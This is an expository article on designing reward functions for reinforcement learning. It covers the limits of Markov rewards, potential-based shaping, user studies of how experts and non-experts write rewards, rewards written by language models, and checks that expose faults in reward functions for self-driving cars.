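How serious these limits are depends on what the reward has to do. If it only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward almost always exists, such as one that gives 1 for every action that follows the policy and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. They chose this test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones affects what the system ends up doing.

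By this test, several rewards can be combined into one only as a weighted sum. Suppose a relief van serves two villages. Plan A brings 10 crates of food a day to the first village and none to the second, and plan B does the opposite. If the goal is to maximize the smaller of the two villages' average deliveries, each plan scores 0, while a daily coin toss between them scores 5. No single reward can rank the coin toss first, because the coin toss's return is the average of the two plans' returns, which can't be higher than both.

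An average of 5 crates doesn't help the village that gets nothing today. Suppose plan C brings 4 crates to each village every day. With weights of w and 1 − w on the two villages, plans A, B and C score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For any w, at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so no weighting selects plan C. A daily reward equal to the smaller of the two villages' deliveries, given at the end of the day, would select it, but the state must then include both villages' running totals for the day. This is the same repair used for the reception robot.

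Skalse and Abate show that strict priorities fail the same test, apart from trivial cases. So do goals that count how many targets a policy meets, and goals that maximize one reward once another has reached a minimum. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that many biological drives work like that minimum. Body temperature and water have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep them within bounds rather than maximize them.

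They add that such goals may need a randomized policy, whereas a policy without randomness can always maximize a single reward. The delivery robot, for example, does best by taking the fast route with probability two thirds each day, which averages exactly 0.1 collisions and about 8.7 parcels.

Risk aversion causes a different difficulty. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed return of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would want the system to take the 5. Economists often represent risk aversion with a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. With the square root, the guaranteed option scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But if the system already has 100, the guaranteed option scores √105 = 10.25 and the gamble averages 10.27, so the better choice depends on the running total. Skalse and Abate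 prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curved function of the return across all trajectories. Again, one remedy is to add the running total to the state.

Memory does not help with attitudes to risk that break independence. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a guaranteed $1 million over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89 percent chance that both options share, which brings $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared outcome shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

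Some instructions concern what could happen rather than what does happen, such as "always be able to get back to the charging dock". In a known building, a designer can list the places from which a robot can't return and penalize entering them, but that list will be wrong in another building. Skalse and Abate prove that every such goal has a suitable reward in each particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal depends on the environment only superficially. This limitation matters because much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that a system can pursue its goal in places its designer has never seen.

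Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. They worry most about completeness, and ask how we would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Philosophers have a test for telling a tie from a missing ranking. If two options are tied, a small bonus for one should decide between them, as 10 cents would between an apple and a banana. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music will probably still be torn after being offered an extra $10 for one of them. A reward function can't represent a missing ranking. Whoever writes it must rank the options or call them tied, and so makes that decision in advance for everyone affected.

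### The dispute over scalar reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximizing a single reward could produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that the reward should be a list of numbers, one for each objective.

Silver and his co-authors' best argument is that pursuing a simple reward in a rich environment can require many abilities. Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it may have to recognize pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand the tides, make tools, and persuade people to help. None of these abilities needs its own reward. Silver and his co-authors also argue that a single number can represent weighted objectives and attitudes to risk, and that a method for the general problem will solve the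 special cases too.

On generality, Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. I think their best argument is that priorities change and people seldom get their weights right the first time.

A system trained on 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × safety receives only the sum, so it has little information to help it adapt if its owner later wants different weights. A system that receives the two scores separately can learn policies for many weightings and switch between them immediately. It can also report how much speed it gave up for safety, which helps people find out what went wrong after an accident. Vamplew and colleagues see the pebble example as a warning because it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes every available resource.

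The two sides are partly answering different questions. Vamplew and colleagues accept that knowledge, imitation and the beginnings of language could come from a single reward, and Silver and his co-authors were not proposing a particular goal for a machine. Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger mathematical case on what a single reward can express, because the claim by Silver and his co-authors about risk fails for Markov rewards unless the state includes the running total of reward.

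Hamidi and Deacon's biological argument is weaker. They observe that food is worth more to a hungry animal and conclude that no single reward fits. But hunger can be part of the state, and they concede that this accounts for such changing weights. Keeping separate scores also only postpones the choice between objectives, because the system still needs a rule for choosing how to act. If that rule is a fixed weighted sum of the scores, a single reward would have produced the same behavior.

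Silver and Sutton have since proposed a reward that changes with feedback. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes their example of a user who wants to learn Spanish, where the reward is the user's exam results. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts how the reward function selects and combines such signals. This partly handles changing priorities, though the system still receives one number at a time.

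### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They take the meaning of a reward function to be the order in which it ranks policies after the rewards are added up and averaged. Two different-looking functions have the same meaning if they produce the same order. Doubling every reward preserves the order, but adding 2 to the reward at every step reversed it for the robot choosing a route out of the building.

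On this view, the proof about the two doors shows a limit of a notation. "Use the same language at both doors" is clear in English but can't be translated into rewards for single greetings. Other notations can express more, though some make computation harder. Bellman's method of planning backward from the end works with Markov rewards, but Abel and Ho list strict priorities as a notation it doesn't work with. Temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until", can express goals about time that Markov rewards can't, and still allows backward planning.

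Two notations with the same meaning can differ in usefulness. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" describe nearly the same goal, but planning one dinner is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

Abel and Ho also warn against combining behaviors when the aim is to combine goals. They imagine a rat that knows two routes to a large cheese, one that stops at a small blue cheese and one that stops at a small pink cheese. Averaging the routes could send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

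### Questions to ask before writing any number

Suppose a designer is about to write a reward for a program that books appointments at a clinic. These questions can expose a problem while it is still cheap to fix:

- Which of these two weeks is better? The designer can describe a dozen pairs of possible weeks and ask the staff to rank each pair. If they can't rank a pair, or their answers go in a circle, somebody has to settle the matter openly before a number settles it for them.
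- Do any weights agree with all the answers? *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats this as a search in which each answer rules out some weights and further questions narrow down the rest. If no weights remain, the list of features may be incomplete, or the goal may not be a weighted sum.
- Is a good average enough? A low average wait can hide one patient who waited six months.
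- Is there a harm that no number of extra appointments could justify? If so, it probably needs a limit of its own.
- Does the value of a booking depend on earlier ones? A second cancellation may be much worse for a patient than the first, in which case the state has to include past cancellations.
- Does the goal concern what the clinic could do, such as always being able to take an emergency? A reward for keeping a slot free may work at this clinic and fail at one with different staffing.
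- Who will change the priorities, and how often? If the clinic expects to revise them every few months, there is a good case for recording waiting times, cancellations and staff overtime as separate scores.

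## Writing a reward function by hand

Once the clinic has answered these questions, the designer can start writing the reward for its booking program. The designer chooses which outcomes matter, how to measure and weight each one, when the program receives its reward, and what discount factor to use.

### From outcomes to a formula

The clinic cares about two outcomes: patients shouldn't wait long, and staff shouldn't have to work late. The program needs measurements of both that it can calculate from the clinic's records. For waiting, the designer might add up the days that this week's patients waited for their appointments. For late work, minutes of overtime will do. The reward for a week is then

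reward = −(days waited) − w × (minutes of overtime),

where w is the weight on overtime. The weight is an exchange rate, and the staff can help to find it by comparing weeks. Suppose week A has 300 days of waiting and 120 minutes of overtime, and week B has 340 days and no overtime. If the staff think these weeks are equally good, 120 minutes of overtime are as bad as 40 days of waiting, so w is 1/3. A third week can check this answer. Week C has 280 days of waiting and 240 minutes of overtime, so its reward is −280 − 80 = −360, compared with −340 for A and B. If the staff prefer week C, the formula is wrong, perhaps because overtime bothers them less once they are staying late anyway.

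A weight makes sense only together with its units. If the clinic starts recording overtime in hours instead of minutes and nobody changes w, the penalty becomes 60 times smaller.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, follow similar steps for tasks where trial runs are expensive or dangerous, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic or giving insulin to a diabetic patient. For the pandemic, the measurements might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. Each measurement comes with a guess at its lowest and highest total over a run. The next step is to compare imagined runs, such as a long strict lockdown with few critical cases and a looser one with more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let the two runs differ in at most two measurements, because they expect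 such pairs to be easier to judge.

The designer also has to decide which event earns the reward. If the clinic's program earns a point for each booking, it can cancel an appointment and book it again for a second point. Giving a point for each patient seen prevents this, but the point arrives weeks after the decision that earned it. With one step per day and γ at 0.9, a penalty 30 days away counts for 4 percent of its full size, so it does little to stop the program from pushing difficult cases into next month. With γ at 0.99, the same penalty counts for 74 percent.

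### Sparse and dense rewards

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward should tell the system "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the book, applies this rule to chess. The program should be rewarded only for the result of the game, not for capturing pawns, because it might otherwise learn to capture pawns even when doing so loses the game.

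Designers often break the rule because a reward for success alone is hard to learn from. Such a reward is called sparse because it is zero at almost every step. Suppose a robot must make ten particular moves in a row and has four possible moves each time. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until its first success every attempt gets the same score. A dense reward gives the robot some feedback at most steps, for example for getting closer to the goal.

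The same difficulty arises with language models, because they usually get a single score for a whole answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists denser rewards as a common response to the weak learning signal. Even Sutton and Barto make an exception to their own rule. One of their book's algorithms adds a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration, as *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out.

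### Shaping without a profitable loop

Reward shaping, the use of extra rewards to guide learning, can easily change the goal. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, five steps from a door it should reach. It earns 1 for each step toward the door, nothing for each step away, and 10 for arriving. Walking straight to the door earns 5 + 10 = 15. Pacing back and forth earns 1 for every two steps, so 100 steps of pacing earn 50, and without a time limit the total grows forever. Discounting doesn't solve the problem, because with a discount factor γ of 0.99, endless pacing still has a return of about 50, and walking to the door has a return of about 14.5.

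In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a system for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. A boat in a video game later circled for points in much the same way.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

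F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the door, and let γ be 1. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns an extra reward of −4 − (−5) = 1. The step back earns −5 − (−4) = −1, so the extra rewards for the loop sum to zero. If the robot starts at distance 5, its extra rewards on the way to the door add up to 5, however much it wanders.

The general argument is that the sum telescopes. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

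(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The system can't influence its starting state, so every policy gets the same extra amount and their ranking doesn't change.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) goes through a proof that also shows why shaping doesn't change which action is best in a given state. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in that state.

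The guarantee has conditions:

- The potential may depend only on the state. A bonus for a particular action isn't covered.
- The formula must use the same γ as the task. Taking the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in a discounted task can change which policy is best.
- The potential must be zero once a run has ended. If falling into a pit ends the run and the pit has a potential of 8, the robot gets a bonus for falling in.
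- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end, so that all returns are finite. A robot that can pace forever violates this condition, even though its loops sum to zero.

When γ is below 1, the extra rewards from a single loop can have a positive sum. With γ at 0.9, stepping from distance 5 to 4 and back has a discounted sum of 1.4 − 0.45 = 0.95. But the robot gains no advantage over walking straight to the door by repeating the loop forever, because both give it a discounted total of 5 in extra rewards.

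Ng and his co-authors also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of extra reward has this guarantee. The guarantee preserves the best policy but does not ensure that training finds it. A good potential is an estimate of the return still to come. A perfect estimate would make learning easy, but a designer who had one would have little need to train the system. In one experiment that Klassen describes, a robot on a grid receives a reward of −1 per step and moves in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each attempt makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, so the potential is −distance/0.8, or −12.5 for a square ten steps from the goal.

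A poor potential can slow learning. If a wall stands between a robot and the door, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards the robot for walking up to the wall and penalizes it for going around. *Keeping Your Distance*, a 2019 paper, notes that simple distance rewards often fail because learning gets stuck in such places.

### Trial and error among experts

Most designers rely on trial and error rather than a formula with a guarantee. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function. Fifteen had shaped it, and seven had removed a loophole after seeing the system exploit it. An earlier survey of research on autonomous driving found trial and error in every publication it covered.

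Booth and her co-authors studied the consequences with a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. It can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

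A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true objective gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. Booth and her co-authors considered functions with values between −1 and 1, removed those that obviously rewarded staying at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained ten agents with each function and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training.

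The ranking depended heavily on the discount factor. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further training runs, its agents averaged roughly 47 steps without hunger per game at γ = 0.8, but about 6 at γ = 0.99. The rankings at two different learning rates, which set how much each experience changes the agent's estimates, had a correlation of 0.11.

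Some of this effect may come from a change in the goal, because a different γ can make a different behavior best. That can't explain the results for different learning rates or algorithms. For 107 functions that people had written, the correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function led to about 28 steps without hunger per game with one algorithm and about 3 with another. An experiment that compares algorithms using a single reward function may therefore mostly show which algorithm its designer had tuned the reward for.

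Booth and her co-authors then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and could watch their agents play. On average they tried about four reward functions. 97 percent of the participants shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective.

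Sixteen of the 30 people (53 percent) submitted a function that failed to encode the task. To pass, a function's best policy had to do as well as the best policy under the true objective, wherever the food and water were. Twenty-five functions passed with the food and water in neighboring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners.

Many participants also overfit, tuning the reward to one learning algorithm. The researchers examined 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final one worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a participant's discarded function gave about 28 steps without hunger per game, while the function they submitted gave 0.2.

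The study used one small game and a one-hour time limit, and people may do better on a project they know well. But the game was far simpler than most real tasks, and the participants knew the true objective exactly.

### Scoring each step by its goodness

Most of the failures came from a natural way of thinking. In the study, 83 percent of the experts rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This gave the following rewards:

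| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The order looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent is lucky and doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 while walking, about 10 while eating (thirst returns after ten steps on average), and −9 on the walk back to the water, hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 for 28 steps, and it is lower if the agent gets thirsty sooner. Staying at the water for that long earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

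The reward of 0.3 was meant to rank being hungry but not thirsty above being both. But the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, and it can collect 0.3 at every step without ever eating. Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them saw that a positive reward at the water would make the agent stay there instead of looking for food.

Potential-based shaping avoids this fault because it rewards an improvement in the value of the agent's state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, contrasts this with direct shaping, which gives the robot the value of its current state as a reward at every step. The expert's ratings might have been usable as potentials, added to a reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

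Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and judge the result, and another to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely without changing the first.

### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

If experts write reward functions badly, other people might do worse and be better off stating a goal. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with participants who mostly had never taken an AI course. They watched a video of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, or a self-driving car that had to charge its battery and deliver a passenger. They then had to write an objective that would produce the behavior in the video. For a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking an action while some fact was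 true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

In the main study, 15 people did this for all three tasks. About 47 percent of their reward functions were correct, compared with 18 percent of their goals. The most common mistake with goals was to include a fact from the middle of the video. People wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end, so their goals were impossible to achieve. A reward table can include such intermediate steps.

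The advantage for rewards disappeared in two follow-up studies. In one, new videos showed which facts had stopped being true, and 73 percent of goals and 67 percent of rewards were correct, though only five people took part. In the other, 15 people gave points only for facts, not actions, and two thirds of both goals and rewards were correct. A separate group of 15 picked which of three videos matched a given objective. They were right 93 percent of the time for goals and 91 percent for rewards.

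People still preferred goals. In the main study, participants took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they rated writing a reward as more work. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier.

These results are consistent with the findings about experts, who failed mainly because of loops, such as drinking forever. The tasks here had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, nothing happened by chance, and the robots couldn't get stuck in loops, so the study left out the hardest part of writing a reward.

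### Reward functions written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward function. In *RLAR* (2026), a coding agent writes scoring programs for training other language models. Its programs include checks for forbidden words, numerical accuracy, consistent units and pronounceability.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested model-written shaping rewards in small grid worlds. In one, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. When rewarded only for success, the agent succeeded 2.3 percent of the time at the end of training. The average was 58.3 percent with functions that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote in one attempt, and the rate was 100 percent with a hand-written function. Results varied widely among the model's functions. Retraining with the same function changed the result very little,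 but a new function could change it from failure to success.

One of the bad functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting these points and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. Others used the wrong action codes or relied on information the game didn't provide. These interface errors disappeared when the researchers gave the model a complete description of the interface.

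The researchers also let the model revise its functions up to three times. After a short training run, they gave it the results, a list of common faults and a warning if, for example, rewards were high but successes rare. The revisions raised the success rate to 97.6 percent. In a harder task with a corridor, the rate rose from 31.2 to 86.7 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for a hand-written function. In a world with four rooms and no key, however, agents did best without any shaping.

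Much of the improvement seems to come from the list of faults. When the model had only the numerical results, its revised functions reached 68.6 percent in the key-and-door task and 11.5 percent in the corridor. Adding the list without the specific warnings raised these figures to 87.6 and 70.7 percent. Wang and colleagues then used the same instructions for single attempts and revisions, testing Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revising. A designer may do as well by describing the known faults at the start, asking for several functions and keeping the one that trains best.

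A more detailed description of the goal does not always produce a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to write rewards and measured how closely each one's ranking of 500 runs matched that of a hidden true reward, where 1 is perfect agreement. In an insulin task that put health risks first, the average score was 0.16 with no description of the priorities, 0.27 with a realistic one, and 0.21 with a very detailed one written by a model that had seen the true reward. When the true reward was the average speed of traffic, the detailed description led to a perfect score.

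In their own method, the model chooses the measurements and then compares pairs of imagined runs, and a program calculates weights that fit its answers. With the same two descriptions, this raised the insulin scores to 0.85 and 0.84. The model apparently had enough information to judge which run was better, but couldn't turn it directly into good weights. In a traffic task that balanced speed against safe distances, however, the method scored about zero with the realistic description, below the 0.27 for asking the model directly. The researchers didn't train systems on these rewards or test whether people can judge imagined runs that may be physically impossible.

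The best reward function can also change during training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained robot controller several times, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compared the copies on the real task. Early in training, either the rankings were unstable or a dense reward ranked best. Later, a reward closer to the true task was consistently best. Starting with the dense reward and switching to the closer one after a short warm-up gave an average final success rate of 16 percent, compared with 2 percent for using the closer reward throughout. A warm-up twice as long gave 9 percent. When language models wrote the candidates, the same short warm-up raised average peak success from 21 to 64 percent for one set of functions, but only from 15 to 21 percent for another.

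## Testing a reward function before training

Training a system just to test its reward function takes time and tempts designers to tune the function to one learning algorithm, as many people did in the Hungry Thirsty study. Designers can find many faults without training by describing a few possible runs, calculating the return of each from the formula, and checking whether the returns rank the runs in a sensible order.

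Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks, which also work for cost functions. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe older research systems, not the cars that companies operate today.

| Check | Question for the designer | Result in the survey |
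|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Do extra rewards encourage a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preferences | Does the run that everyone thinks is worse get the lower return? | 7 of 9 functions scored a crash above a parked car |
| Risk | At what crash rate are driving and parking equally good? | All 9 allowed a higher rate than a drunk teenager's |
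| Loopholes | Can bad behavior earn more than good behavior? | No catastrophic case, but one milder one |
| Missing outcomes | Does something people care about have no term? | All 10 functions missed at least one outcome |
| Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the function until training went well? | Yes, for all 8 teams that described their process |
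| Incomplete description | Does the paper give the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, but failing any of the last three is only a warning. The loophole check normally starts from odd behavior in a trained system, though a designer can also apply it to imagined behavior. The other checks don't require a training run.

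### A crash and a parked car

The preference check uses pairs of drives where nearly everyone would agree which one is better. Knox and colleagues paired a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. They assumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car.

One of the functions they scored was a reward that Jianyu Chen and colleagues published in 2019 for driving through a simulated roundabout. At its best speed of 5 meters per second, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second. It loses 0.1 points in every tenth of a second, 10 points for a crash and 1 point for leaving its lane. Suppose the route is 125 meters long. The car takes 12.5 seconds to get halfway, so the return for the crash is

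125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 10 − 1 = 601.5.

A parked car loses 0.1 points 500 times before the 50-second time limit, so its return is −50. The drive that ends in a crash has a return more than 650 points higher. The moving car earns enough to offset the crash penalty of 10 in a fifth of a second, even though the penalty looks large next to the other numbers in the formula. The penalty would have to be above 661 for the parked car to score higher than the car that crashes.

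Seven of the nine functions that Knox and colleagues could score had this fault. (In the tenth paper, a collision seems to have been impossible.) One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The calculations rest on assumptions, such as a route of 1 km where a paper gave no length. They also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would probably not have made the functions look much stricter, because with ten steps per second and γ at 0.99, a crash 30 seconds away counts for only 5 percent of its penalty.

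### How much risk the function allows

Putting a certain crash below a parked car is a very low standard, because real driving involves a small chance of a crash. The risk check asks how small that chance has to be before driving is better than staying parked. The answer is the break-even point that the continuity axiom requires, and Knox and colleagues call it an indifference point. If p is the probability of a successful trip, and G is the return, the designer solves

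G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful trip 100 and a crash −100. This function passes the preference check. But if p is the probability of a successful trip, the equation becomes 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p = 0.5. A car that crashes on half its trips therefore averages the same score as a parked one, and a car that crashes slightly less often scores better.

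A designer can also solve the equation for the penalty. If the most that people will accept is one crash in 100,000 trips, p is 0.99999, and

G(crash) = −(0.99999 × 100) / 0.00001 = −9,999,900.

The penalty has to be about 10 million, not 100. Only the ratio between the crash penalty and the reward for a successful trip matters, so 1 for a successful trip and about −100,000 for a crash would work equally well. Few people would arrive at that ratio by picking numbers that look reasonable together.

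The score for parking matters as well. If the designer adds a penalty for standing still, so that a parked car scores −50 instead of 0, the first example breaks even at p = 0.25, which means driving scores as well as parking on average even if three trips in four end in a crash.

To compare functions written for trips of different lengths, Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometers per crash. At the break-even point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens half a trip later, so

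kilometers per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

With trips of 10 km, the function with a penalty of 100 breaks even at one crash every 15 km, and the function with a penalty of 10 million breaks even at one crash about every 1 million km.

The seven functions that scored a crash above a parked car allow any crash rate at all. The other two were not much stricter. One, for turning at a junction, gave about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put until time ran out and 0.8 for success, which works out at 0.11 km per crash. The strictest of the nine, for driving through crowds on routes of about 40 meters, broke even at 1.02 km per crash. (The article prints a return of −515.71 for that crash. The function's own formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

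Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 crash by multiplying the crash rate for US drivers of that age by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer as this estimate.

Under that strictest function, whether a trip scores better than staying parked also depends on how parking is scored. A successful trip returns about −31, and the parked car scores −120 only because it loses points every second until the time limit. If the owner could leave the car switched off for a return of 0, even a perfect trip would score worse than not going.

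The equation doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, so the designer has to get it from somewhere else. One source is accident statistics. Another is the dollar value that governments already put on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life saved in 2020, so a penalty in the millions is less strange than it looks. If passengers value a trip at $20, the department's figure puts the break-even point at one death in about 580,000 trips.

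### The car that never moves

There is a practical objection to such penalties. A car that is just starting to learn crashes often. If every crash costs 10 million points, the car will correctly learn that it isn't good enough to drive, and it will stay parked and never improve. The size of the problem is easy to work out for a function that gives 100 for success and 0 for parking:

| Crash rate of the current policy | Driving beats parking if the penalty is below |
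|---|---|
| 1 in 10 trips | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 99,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | about 10 million |

Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or openly use shaping to help a beginner. They also use the table to argue against a permanently low penalty. A penalty that suits a beginner is far too small for a better driver, so it would have to change as the car improves, but the definition of a good trip should stay the same. They suggest setting the true penalty first, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it in steps to the true value, so that the leniency helps early learning without lowering the standard for the final policy.

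The reply is sound in principle, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it. They leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

Later experiments give each side some support. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in two simulators and kept the crash penalty tiny, so that the car would not lose points for starting to drive. They also saw cars get stuck standing still, but because a motionless car could collect shaping rewards, not because of a large crash penalty. In one simulator, they got past the problem by starting each run with the car already moving at the speed of a human driver, so it could not avoid driving. This is close to the first remedy that Knox and colleagues propose, which also removes the choice of whether to set off.

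### Driving rewards of 2025 and 2026

Newer driving rewards use much the same components as older ones. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes rewards that designers calculate from collisions, road departures, progress and smoothness, and others that come from a trained reward model. A designer can test either kind by using it to score a crash and a parked car.

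CaRL's reward gives the car points for the percentage of the route it completes, up to 100. Offenses such as speeding reduce the points it earns at that moment. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. A crash halfway therefore scores 50 − 1 = 49, a parked car scores 0, and a successful trip scores 100. Because the crash scores higher than staying parked, this reward fails the preference check in the same way as the seven older ones.

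The reward does better on other checks. Its total is limited, so the car can't collect points forever, and it measures progress without prescribing a way to drive. The best possible policy completes every route without a crash. On a benchmark that combines route completion with penalties for offenses, the car trained with this reward scored 64, while one trained with Roach, a popular shaped reward, scored 22. The faulty order matters little while the car only drives in a simulator, but it would matter if someone used the same number to decide whether the car was fit for the road.

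When Knox and colleagues tried to write a driving reward themselves, they found another weakness in rewarding the percentage of a route completed. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest. Both earn the same average reward because they complete 50 percent of the route on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

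Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with two reward functions in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. The simpler one covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, with a collision weight of 0.5. The other has many more terms and a collision weight of 3. The simpler function correctly ranks a parked car, which scores 0, above a crash, which scores less. The risk check is harder to pass because, if the penalty for a crash is 0.5, the reward for arriving would have to be about 0.000005 for the function to break even at one crash in 100,000 trips.

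However, a lenient function does not necessarily produce a reckless car. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy that takes the weights as an input, so that they could change its driving style without retraining it. When they cut the collision weight from 3 to 0.3, the share of difficult test scenes in which the car caused a crash rose from 3.7 to 4.9 percent. This was a fairly small increase for a tenfold cut, perhaps because most of the remaining crashes came from a lack of skill. The risk check shows which crash rates would be acceptable under a function, but a driving test is needed to measure how often the trained car crashes.

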